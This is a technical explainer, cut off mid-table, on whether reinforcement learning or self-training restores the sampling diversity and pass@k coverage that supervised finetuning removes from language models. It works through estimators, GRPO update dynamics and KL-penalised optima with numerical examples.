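# Can reinforcement learning or self-generated data restore the sampling diversity that finetuning removes from language models?

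## What is measured, and what would count as recovery

A language model samples its answers at random, so it can give many different answers to the same problem. Further training (finetuning) often narrows this range until most samples give the same answer or follow the same line of reasoning, an effect called diversity collapse. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) reported this effect in models finetuned on reasoning tasks in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations. As the models' single answers improved, their chance of producing at least one right answer in many samples fell, and the researchers wrote in the abstract that this chance "fails to recover with reinforcement learning or self-improvement".

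The claim matters because many current methods rely on drawing many samples. Developers often use a checker or a vote to pick one answer from many, which helps only if at least one of them is right. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), Codex, an OpenAI model finetuned on code, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Reinforcement learning also depends on sampling, since it can reward a right answer only if the model produces one.

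### Sampling, and what each stage trains on

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. On a mathematics problem, the result is a chain of reasoning that ends in a final answer. Two settings change the probabilities used in the draw without changing the model. At temperature T, a token with raw score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so the lower T is, the more the draws concentrate on the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens by drawing only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, for example 0.95.

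Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model. Supervised finetuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers, written by people or other models, by raising the probability of each token in them. Some developers add preference training on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, or simply RL) usually comes last. The model samples its own answers, an automatic check gives each a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the update makes the rewarded answers more likely. Many versions also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a fixed earlier version of itself.

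GRPO, a common RL algorithm, samples a group of answers to one problem. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight with two right answers, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The "self-improvement" in the original claim is what other researchers call self-training. The model samples answers, a check usually removes the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the remaining answers, often over several rounds.

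Olmo 3, an open family of models with public checkpoints (saved versions) from every stage, shows the usual order. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), its "Think" version went through pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens, SFT on roughly 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, preference training on some 200,000 pairs, and then RL with a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts. Another version, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RL. "The model before RL" is therefore a base model for RL-Zero but a heavily finetuned model for Think.

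### Pass@k

Let p be the probability that a single sample solves a given problem, counting every chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer. All of k independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a single problem, pass@1 is p, the probability that one sample is correct. Researchers compute pass@k for each problem in a benchmark and average the results. The average estimates coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k samples.

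The order of those two steps matters. Suppose Model A solves each of ten problems with probability 0.3, while Model B solves each of six of them with probability 0.95 and each of the other four with probability 0.001.

| Samples (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Model B is better with a single sample, but Model A is ahead from the third sample on. Extra samples help Model B very little because it already solves six problems almost every time and almost never solves the rest. Averaging success rates across problems before applying the formula would hide this. Model B's mean success rate of 0.57 would give a pass@32 of 1.00, while the true figure is 0.61. SFT tends to make models like A more like B, which is how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls at larger k.

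In practice p is unknown. Chen and colleagues draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the fraction of all possible sets of k samples, taken from the n, that contain at least one right answer. It is correct on average, whereas the obvious shortcut of putting c/n in place of p comes out too low. With one right answer in 100 samples and k = 32, the proper estimate is 0.32 and the shortcut gives 0.275.

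Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) used the shortcut with 100 samples per problem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, their longer paper on the same phenomenon. The shortcut underestimates pass@k mostly on problems that a model solves a few per cent of the time. A more diverse checkpoint probably has more such problems, so the shortcut should slightly understate the drop in pass@k and is unlikely to have created it.

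*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate of pass@k requires at least k samples. Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in p, the probability that a single sample is correct, and n samples allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials of degree n or less. An unbiased estimate of pass@1,024 therefore takes at least 1,024 samples for every problem at every checkpoint.

### Coverage is not variety

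When *LUMOS* (2026) defines pass@k, it notes that the metric does not measure how much the correct solutions differ. A model that wrote the same correct proof every time would have perfect coverage but no variety. Variety among correct solutions, meaning how much a model's correct answers to one problem differ in method, needs its own measure, and researchers have tried several.

Dang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They computed the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and the average similarity of the texts' embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). The share of distinct final answers is poorly suited to measuring variety among correct solutions, because when a problem has one right answer, final answers differ only through mistakes. A model can therefore score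 lower on this measure just by making fewer errors.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring embedding distance both over all outputs and over only the correct ones. When they excluded errors, about 83% of the diversity loss remained on a test of instruction following, 57–64% on mathematics, and under 10% on HumanEval, the programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced. A reported loss of diversity can therefore be mostly a real narrowing or mostly the removal of mistakes, depending on the task.

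Another common measure is token entropy, the average uncertainty in the model's choice of the next token. It takes little compute to track during training, but it doesn't distinguish rewording from a new idea. In *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gui and colleagues found a failure that entropy easily misses, in which agents' reasoning kept varying in its wording while it drifted towards generic templates with little connection to the task.

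*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to measure differences in method. It counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use, how they set up the problem, or their viewpoint (coordinates rather than classical geometry, for instance). Seventeen annotators labelled 80 pairs of solutions using this definition, with two annotators to each pair, and the two agreed on 80% of the pairs. A language model judge then matched the settled human labels 85% of the time. The usual measures matched those labels poorly. Light rewording could make two solutions with the same approach score as further apart, by word overlap or embedding distance, than two solutions with different approaches.

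Lee and colleagues used the judge to count the distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO raised its pass@32 on olympiad problems from 60.3% to 64.4%. The same training run reduced the average number of approaches from 2.30 to 1.79 on a separate set of problems, chosen because they can be solved in several ways. The definition of a distinct approach is a judgement call, and the human check on it is small, but it is closer to what people mean by "different ways of solving a problem" than any of the automatic measures.

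### What a comparison depends on

Whether a method counts as restoring diversity depends on which checkpoint it is compared with. In Karouzos and colleagues' figures for the Olmo 3 Think model, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity, preference training removed another 4 points, and RL put 4 points back. RL therefore increased diversity relative to the checkpoint just before it, but the finished model still had only 38% of the base model's diversity. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons can mislead readers.

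**The number of samples.** In the table above, Model B wins at k = 1, loses at k = 8, and would tie by k = 10,000. Studies stop at very different values of k. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pass@k to measure the "expansion" of a model's reasoning and stops at k = 8 to save computation. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32, on the ground that a very large k inflates scores and blurs the differences between models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes up to 1,024. Its finding that base models overtake RL-trained ones often appears only at tens or hundreds of samples, so a gain at k = 8 does not contradict a loss at k = 256.

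Yue and colleagues point out that even uniformly random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of samples, so no value of k shows what a model "can" do in an absolute sense. The useful notion is effective support, the answers a model produces often enough to appear within a feasible number of samples. Correct answers to Model B's four hard problems are outside its effective support at 32 samples, where each problem has a 3% chance of being solved, and arguably inside it at 1,024, where the chance is 64%.

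The best sampling temperature for pass@k rises with k. For one model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found an optimum of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A finetuned model's output is already more concentrated than its base model's, so comparing the two at the same temperature may favor one of them. Yue and colleagues controlled for this by raising the RL-trained model's temperature until the entropy of its output matched the base model's. The RL-trained model still trailed at large k, so temperature did not fully explain the gap for those models.

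The cap on answer length is easier to overlook. A chain of reasoning that hits the cap before stating an answer counts as wrong. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found that raising the cap alone changed pass@64 by more than fifty points, which is larger than most of the disputed differences between training methods.

**Lucky guesses.** According to *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), pass@k at large k is open to guessing because one success in k attempts earns full credit and mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer. Answers on AIME, a widely used competition benchmark, are integers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guess succeeds with probability 0.001. Model B's success rate on its four hard problems could be pure chance, and with 1,024 samples per problem it would still get credit for about 2.6 of them on average.

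Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or lucky guesses. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples, 24 of 25 had at least one sound chain of reasoning from the base model, and 23 of 25 from the RL-trained one. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing does not seem to explain their result, though the AIME numbers are tiny. Guessing is less of a concern with code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

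Checking reasoning by hand does not scale, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if its final answer is correct and a language-model judge approves its reasoning. The idea is sensible, but the judges are poor at detecting errors. Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer intact. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered copies. Until better judges exist, results on code and results with hand-checked reasoning deserve more weight at large k than short-answer mathematics scores based only on the final answer.

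### Two tests of recovery

A model passes the coverage test if its pass@k, at a stated large k, returns to the level of a named reference checkpoint on the same problems. Both models need enough tokens to finish their answers and a temperature that does not put either at a disadvantage. A model passes the variety test if its correct solutions to a problem again show as many distinct approaches as the reference checkpoint's did. This test must compare equal numbers of correct solutions, because a model that is right more often would otherwise have more chances to show a second method. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, GRPO passed the coverage test, with the base model as reference and k = 32, but failed the variety test.

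A method sharpens a model if it raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k flat or lower, and expands it if it raises both. Expansion can fall short of recovery. For example, if pass@256 is 0.90 for the base model, 0.70 after SFT and 0.80 after RL, then RL has expanded the finetuned model's coverage but regained only half of what SFT removed.

Dang and colleagues' claim is about pass@k, so it should be judged by the coverage test. According to Yue and colleagues, the RL evidence for the claim came from a single model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K, and Dang and colleagues did not examine how the RL-trained model relates to its base. The wording of Dang and colleagues' abstract is much broader than that experiment.

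## How supervised finetuning narrows a model's samples

SFT lowers a model's cross-entropy loss. For one example answer, the loss is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token given the tokens before it. The loss reaches zero only when all of these probabilities are 1. Each training step raises the score of the example's token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability it already had. An equally good continuation loses probability just as a mistake does, because a single example doesn't show which alternatives are valid.

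Small changes in token probabilities compound over a whole answer. If a model gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.97, about 5% of its samples will reproduce that solution word for word. If that probability rises to 0.995, about 61% will.

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model produces solutions in the same proportions as the training data, for example 60 to 40 if a problem had two solutions in that ratio. When the data has only one solution per problem, the loss is lowest when the model gives that solution a probability of 100%, and each further epoch (a full pass over the data) moves the model closer to this. The same parameters also produce the answers to new problems, so the model becomes more confident there too, including where its preferred answer is wrong.

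Dang and colleagues reproduced this in a linear classifier that assigns points in 1,000 dimensions to one of two groups. Once such a classifier separates its training points, further training keeps enlarging its weights, which pushes its predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1. On 400 test points, pass@1 kept improving while pass@k fell. The researchers extend this result to language models only by analogy, saying that something similar "likely arises" there.

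Part of the pattern shows up in current language models. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the loss on held-out examples fell over the first two epochs and then rose again, while a judge's score for the finetuned task held steady. Growing overconfidence would have this effect, because the loss penalises confident errors heavily and so can rise even if the number of errors stays the same. However, the experiment did not measure pass@k.

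### Why overconfidence wastes samples

The best level of confidence depends on how many samples a model may draw. Suppose that, on some class of problems, a model's first-choice answer is right 80% of the time and its second choice is right the other 20%. With one sample, the model should always give its first choice. With k samples, where k is at least 2, coverage is highest when the probability q of the first choice satisfies

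q / (1 − q) = (0.8 / 0.2)^(1/(k − 1)).

This gives q = 0.80 for two samples and 0.52 for sixteen. A model with q = 0.99 has a pass@1 of 0.79 but a pass@16 of only 0.83. At q = 0.52, pass@1 drops to 0.51 but pass@16 is almost 1. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) proved a more general bound for models whose more confident answers are more often right. The formula is the two-answer case of that bound.

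They then finetuned the Llama-3-8B base model on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. The model learned to state the final answer without any reasoning.

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

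Pass@1 rose with every epoch, while pass@256 fell by nearly a third overall. To see whether overconfidence was responsible, the researchers tracked the probability of the model's greedy answer, which is built by taking the most likely token at every step. That probability grew from epoch to epoch, and by the end only a small portion of the model's high-confidence answers were correct. Extra samples mostly repeated the same wrong answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model behaved the same way.

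This result clearly demonstrates overconfidence but is weak evidence about reasoning. A model that answers in a few tokens and is right 4% of the time can reach 82.5% in thousands of attempts largely by spreading its guesses over plausible values. Between the first and fourth epochs, the model's guesses became less varied, which is not obviously the same as losing variety in its solution methods.

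Chen, Raventós and colleagues also examined which training problems hurt pass@k. At several points during training, they computed how a small step on a batch of new problems would change a test loss based on pass@k. Early on, problems of every difficulty lowered this loss. Near the end of the first epoch, problems from the two easiest levels no longer did, and those from the easiest level raised it. The model had not seen these problems before, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. Training on a problem the model can already solve may have much the same effect as training on a familiar one, because it mainly makes the model more confident.

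### The loss in models that reason

Dang and colleagues finetuned two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 problems with worked solutions from MetaMath, a collection of reworded problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Training lasted ten epochs, or 1,710 steps. Because the examples were rewordings, the same underlying problem could appear more than ten times during training. The researchers tested the models on GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH, drawing 100 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.8, top-p of 0.9 and top-k of 50.

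Pass@1 improved throughout, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined. Finetuning first raised pass@k and later reversed some of that gain, so the decline from an early SFT checkpoint alone does not show that the final model covered fewer problems than the base model. According to Dang and colleagues, Cobbe and colleagues had already reported the same pattern in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), where pass@1 rose steadily during finetuning on GSM8K but pass@k began to fall soon after the start.

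Gemma's samples on GSM8K became less diverse by all three of Dang and colleagues' measures. The model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each problem, as well as a single answer. The measures covered all 100 samples, including wrong ones, so part of the drop in diversity must come from the model making fewer mistakes.

After finetuning, the right answer often still ranked high in the model's probabilities but was too improbable to appear in a handful of samples. With ordinary top-p sampling, the best pass@2 on GSM8K among Gemma's SFT checkpoints was 0.57. Dang and colleagues estimated that it would be 0.76 if the model could instead submit its two most probable distinct answers. With four answers, the corresponding figures were 0.67 and 0.83. The gain comes partly from always including the most probable answer, which independent sampling can miss, and partly from never submitting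 the same answer twice.

Raising the temperature recovers only part of the lost diversity. At a temperature of 1.5, the last SFT checkpoint gave more varied answers, but its average error rate also rose, because a higher temperature makes bad tokens more likely along with good alternatives.

### What the spread of success rates explains

Dang and colleagues found that as SFT continued, Gemma's average error rate fell, but its error rates on individual problems increasingly clustered near 0 and 1. Narrowing produces this pattern because a model that gives nearly the same answer in every sample has an error rate close to 0 on a problem if that answer is right and close to 1 if it is wrong.

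To connect this to pass@k, they derived a bound from the mean and variance of the error rates. Let e = 1 − p be the error rate on one problem, and let E[·] stand for the average over problems. Average pass@k is then 1 − E[e^k]. For k of at least 2, e^k is a convex function of e², which means that its average is at least as large as its value at the average of e² (Jensen's inequality):

E[e^k] ≥ (E[e²])^(k/2).

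The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so E[e²] = (E[e])² + Var(e). Putting the two together gives

average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((E[e])² + Var(e))^(k/2).

Dang and colleagues call the average error rate the bias, and describe the result as a trade-off between bias and variance. During SFT, bias falls, which raises the bound, and variance grows, which lowers it. They say the growth in variance "directly explains the drop in Pass@k".

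The inequality does not support that conclusion. It sets an upper bound on pass@k, and that bound can fall while pass@k stays the same. A lower bound would prove a decline only if it were below the old pass@k. The bound can even move in the opposite direction from pass@k, as Models A and B from the earlier example show. Model A fails with probability 0.7 on every problem, so its variance is zero, and its bound for eight samples equals its true pass@8 of 0.94. Model B has a much larger variance but a lower average error. Its bound is slightly higher, at 0.97, but its true pass@8 is only 0.60.

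The bound fails here because the mean and variance give too little information about the problems a model almost never solves, which are the ones that matter at large k. The full distribution of error rates is better evidence. If finetuning spread out the error rates without changing their average, pass@k would have to fall for every k above 1, because e^k is convex in the error rate e. In practice the average error falls too, so the outcome depends on how many problems end up with an error rate close to 1. Dang and colleagues observed a pile-up of problems there, which accounts for the drop in pass@k even though the bound fails.

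### The same narrowing in open-ended writing

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with one right answer. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied writing tasks, where many responses are acceptable. They finetuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with example responses. They then measured how much the words and phrases in several responses to the same prompt overlapped, using Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 where higher means less variety.

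On short instructions, overlap rose in all six models, including from 12.7 to 44.5 for Mistral-12B and from 8.4 to 35.9 for Pythia-12B. On story continuations, it roughly doubled in five of the six but fell slightly for Qwen-3-8B, from 24.9 to 22.3. Qwen-3-8B is a poor baseline because its developers had already trained it further after pretraining, and the researchers noticed that it kept producing step-by-step reasoning even when asked for a story.

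Self-BLEU compares only wording, and some of the variety in base models' samples comes from bad writing. A language-model judge rated Mistral's stories 3.9 out of 5 before finetuning and 4.8 after. Even so, the change is large and consistent enough that the narrowing is probably not limited to small models or mathematics. Changing fewer parameters does not seem to prevent it either, since Klypa and Cherednichenko trained only small add-on matrices (low-rank adapters) and left the original weights fixed.

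Two suggested causes of this narrowing are that the model neglects rare patterns in the finetuning data and that it forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. Training losses designed to counter each cause preserved more variety than cross-entropy did, which indirectly supports the explanation. The mathematics experiments compared finetuned models only with one another, so they do not show whether SFT reduced coverage below that of the base models.

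### When finetuning does not lower pass@k

Dang and colleagues also report a run in which pass@k did not fall. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a broad set of mathematics, science and coding questions with long answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME problems, pass@1 grew at a constant rate. Pass@16 and pass@32 also grew, but their growth slowed from around the third epoch. The diversity measures still showed some collapse, but it was too weak to outweigh what the model was learning.

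Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, argue that SFT on reasoning traces adds new ways of reaching the right answer. They compared Qwen base models of three sizes with versions that DeepSeek had finetuned on R1's answers. For each problem, they drew 256 samples, separated the correct from the incorrect, and grouped samples whose texts shared enough short character sequences. They counted each group of correct samples as one distinct correct path.

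| Model size | AIME 2024, base → SFT | AIME 2025, base → SFT | AMC 2023, base → SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4.4 → 22.2 | 4.4 → 14.4 | 15.1 → 26.4 |
| 7B | 7.3 → 39.1 | 3.6 → 16.3 | 19.9 → 23.8 |
| 14B | 7.5 → 38.5 | 6.7 → 21.2 | 32.8 → 24.1 |

SFT raised the number of correct paths in eight of nine comparisons. It also raised the 7B model's count on the HumanEval programming problems, from 23.6 to 48.9. The one decline was in the largest model on AMC 2023, the contest where the base models already found the most correct paths. This is consistent with the idea that SFT narrows a model mainly where it has little left to learn, but one case is not enough to establish this.

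These counts do not meet the variety test for recovery, because they do not compare equal numbers of correct solutions. They also depend heavily on how similar two texts must be to count as one group. For the 7B model on AIME 2024, a looser cutoff gives a smaller increase, from 3.3 to 5.6, while a different measure of text similarity gives a larger one, from 8.2 to 85.2. The increase is robust, but its size is close to arbitrary. Shared character sequences reflect phrasing, so some of the new "paths" may be the same method in different words.

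There is better evidence that SFT can increase coverage than that it can increase variety. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites pass@k results from Matsutani and colleagues and from Yue and colleagues as evidence that SFT can enlarge the set of problems a model can solve. Variety may shrink at the same time, as it did when Olmo 3 Think went through SFT on reasoning traces.

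### Which kinds of finetuning cause the loss

The MetaMath and MATH experiments differ from much of the SFT behind recent reasoning models in three ways. They used a narrow set of problems similar to those in the test, made many passes over it, and included one solution for each wording of a problem. The evidence is better for some of these differences than for others.

**Repetition** has the most direct support. In runs by Dang and colleagues and by Chen, Raventós and colleagues, pass@k at larger k declined over successive epochs, while the model and data stayed the same within each run. Repetition can also harm other abilities. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a Qwen3-8B model finetuned on a customer-support task passed 73% of a separate test of instruction following after two epochs but only 34% after eight. Finetuning with low-rank adapters led to similar losses.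 Repetition does not always harm reasoning, however. Yu and colleagues cite two studies in which training for several epochs was important for learning from long reasoning traces.

Finetuning on **a single solution per problem**, even for several epochs, does not necessarily make a model's samples less diverse. DeepSeek's finetuned models had learned from several responses to each problem, so Matsutani and colleagues tested the effect of using only one. They finetuned the 1.5B model for five epochs on s1k-1.1, a small collection of problems with long reasoning traces. The number of correct paths rose from 4.4 to 6.9 on AIME 2024 and from 15.1 to 27.6 on AMC 2023. The number of distinct wrong paths more than doubled, so the model's samples had become more varied overall.

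**Narrow data** is the hardest to assess. The runs in which pass@k fell used short solutions or bare answers, and tested the model on the same type of problem it was trained on. The runs with better outcomes used long traces from a much stronger model. But the two groups also differed in the model being trained, answer length and test difficulty, and none of these experiments varies one factor while holding the others fixed. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that many conclusions across research on reasoning SFT remain correlational.

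SFT can increase pass@k by raising the success rate on problems that a model almost never solves, but it can also make the model more certain of answers it already prefers, which tends to reduce pass@k. The finding about easy problems suggests that the harmful conditions are those in which the second effect dominates, as it does once the model fits its examples well. The model reaches that point quickly on a narrow dataset, and eventually on any dataset if the examples are repeated enough. When the data contain only one solution per problem, nothing in them favors keeping an alternative. Long traces from a stronger model leave a small model with much more to learn, so the gains on hard problems can outweigh the effect of added certainty for several epochs.

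On this account, the loss of diversity results from continuing SFT after a model has little left to learn from its examples, and SFT does not necessarily cause it. The best-documented case of falling pass@k in models that reason is also limited. It covers two models of at most about 2 billion parameters, trained for ten epochs on reworded textbook-style problems and compared with their own early SFT checkpoints.

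## How reinforcement learning redistributes probability among answers

RL trains on a model's own samples, so most of the training signal comes from the answers the model already gives most often. RL is therefore unlikely to bring back methods that SFT has made rare. Several researchers have tried to prove this in simplified models, but their results concern variety among correct solutions more than coverage.

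### A single update

Suppose a finetuned model solves a problem by algebra with probability 0.80, by geometry with probability 0.05 and by checking cases with probability 0.05, and gets it wrong with probability 0.10. Suppose also that each of these four outcomes has its own adjustable score θ, and that the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j).

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, draws one answer and checks it. If the answer is wrong, nothing changes. If it is right, every score changes by

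Δθ_i = η (d_i − p_i),

where η is the step size and d_i is 1 for the answer the model drew and 0 for the others. When the model draws algebra, algebra's score rises by 0.20η. When it draws geometry, geometry's score rises by 0.95η. A single draw of geometry therefore has a larger effect, but algebra comes up sixteen times as often. The average change in a score over all possible draws is

E[Δθ_i] = η p_i (r_i − r̄),

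where r_i is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward, here 0.90. This gives +0.080η for algebra, +0.005η each for geometry and checking cases, and −0.090η for the wrong answer. Algebra pulls ahead even though all three methods earn the same reward.

GRPO has the same tendency. In a group of eight samples with seven algebra solutions and one wrong answer, each correct sample gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. With a step size of 1, averaged over the group, algebra rises from 0.80 to 0.87 and the wrong answer falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Geometry and checking cases each fall from 0.050 to 0.039. Neither method was sampled, so their scores stayed the same, but algebra gained enough to take probability from them as well as from the wrong answer. At geometry's starting probability of 0.050, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no geometry solution.

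Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace the problem to the RL objective, which counts only the total probability of correct answers. A model that always uses algebra and a model that splits its samples evenly among the three methods both reach the maximum, so the objective does not favor the second. The model that training produces depends on which answers are sampled. An answer whose probability is far below one over the group size will usually be missing from the group, and then it gets no direct reinforcement.

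*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a continuous-time version of these dynamics in which an answer with zero probability stays at zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but training will rarely sample an answer outside the model's effective support.

### Groups that give no signal

GRPO needs a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, to learn anything. If each sample is right with probability p, all G samples are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

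1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate (p) | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47% |

On a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight give no signal because all eight answers are wrong. The difficulty is in sampling a correct answer. When one appears among seven wrong ones, it scores +2.65, so the update strongly reinforces it.

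*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a group is mixed, the average GRPO update is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by a positive factor that depends on p. The derivation assumes that the model has barely changed since it produced the samples. GRPO therefore changes how much the model learns from each problem, but it still favors answers that are already common, as the ordinary policy gradient does.

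The formula also shows how SFT can leave RL with less to learn from, even as accuracy improves. Model A from the earlier example solves every problem 30% of the time, so 94% of its groups of eight would be mixed. Model B has a higher average accuracy, but only about 21% of its groups would be mixed, because its success rates are all close to 0 or 1.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, looked for this difference in two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model before any RL. One had been finetuned on solutions with varied sequences of reasoning steps, and the other on solutions that resembled one another. Each version attempted 64 mathematics problems eight times. The version trained on varied solutions gave both right and wrong answers on 54.7% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for the other, although its average accuracy was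 slightly lower. We would expect a difference in this direction from the formula, but the gap is only five problems.

### Why equally good methods drift apart

Dang and colleagues studied the long-run result of such updates in a bandit, a model in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, and receives a reward. Their bandit has one bad arm with a reward of 0 and K good arms with a reward of 1, each representing a successful way of answering the same problem. They proved that, without a KL penalty and with a small enough step size, both REINFORCE and GRPO converge with probability 1 to a policy that always chooses a single good arm, even if all the good arms start out equally likely.

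Under REINFORCE, arms with equal probabilities and equal rewards can separate by chance. Suppose two good arms each have probability 0.5 and the bad arm has disappeared. The first draw moves the gap between their scores by η in favor of whichever arm came up, which makes that arm more likely to come up next time. At 0.99 and 0.01, each draw of the more likely arm widens the gap by 0.02η, while each draw of the other arm narrows it by 1.98η. These effects cancel on average, but the less likely arm comes up only about once in a hundred updates, so the policy can stay near a single arm for a long time.

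While the model still makes mistakes, there is also a systematic push towards the favorite, as in the algebra example. According to Lochab and colleagues, the expected growth in the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities under GRPO is

η A G (p₁ − p₂),

where A is the advantage, meaning the score that GRPO gives each correct sample. The push therefore grows as the two probabilities move apart. Lochab and colleagues tested this in a simulated policy with three correct outputs, where they could track every probability exactly. GRPO concentrated the policy on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs started out equally likely, the winner was arbitrary.

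Their formula treats A as fixed, but A shrinks as mistakes disappear and is zero in a group with no mistakes. At a success rate of 99%, about 92% of groups of eight produce no update. GRPO may therefore leave the model using several methods for a long time on a problem it almost always solves. Dang and colleagues' theorem describes the limit of infinitely many updates and gives no rate, so it can't be used to predict how close a training run of a few hundred or a few thousand steps would get to that limit.

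Dang and colleagues' proof also has a gap. It depends on the claim that the odds against the leading arm fall on average with every update. Let u be how much the leader's score gains on a rival's in one update. The update multiplies the rival's odds relative to the leader by e^(−u), so the claim requires the average of e^(−u) to be less than 1. They show instead that the average of e^u is greater than 1, which does not imply this. Under REINFORCE, u averages almost zero once mistakes are very rare. Because e^(−u) is convex, its average is then above 1, and the claim fails.

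REINFORCE does tend to stay near one arm, but this argument does not establish that it settles there permanently. Permanent settling is better supported for GRPO, where every mixed group pushes the leading arm further ahead on average.

### What a KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty, there is an exact formula for the best policy. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the reference model, the fixed model from which the penalty measures distance. For a single problem, RL maximises

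J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve J. This means that r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that this is the only optimum, because J(π) equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

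With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(5), or about 148, and leaves the weight of the wrong answer unchanged. In the algebra example, the weights add up to 133.7.

| Answer | Starting probability | Weight before renormalising | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.80 | 118.7 | 0.888 |
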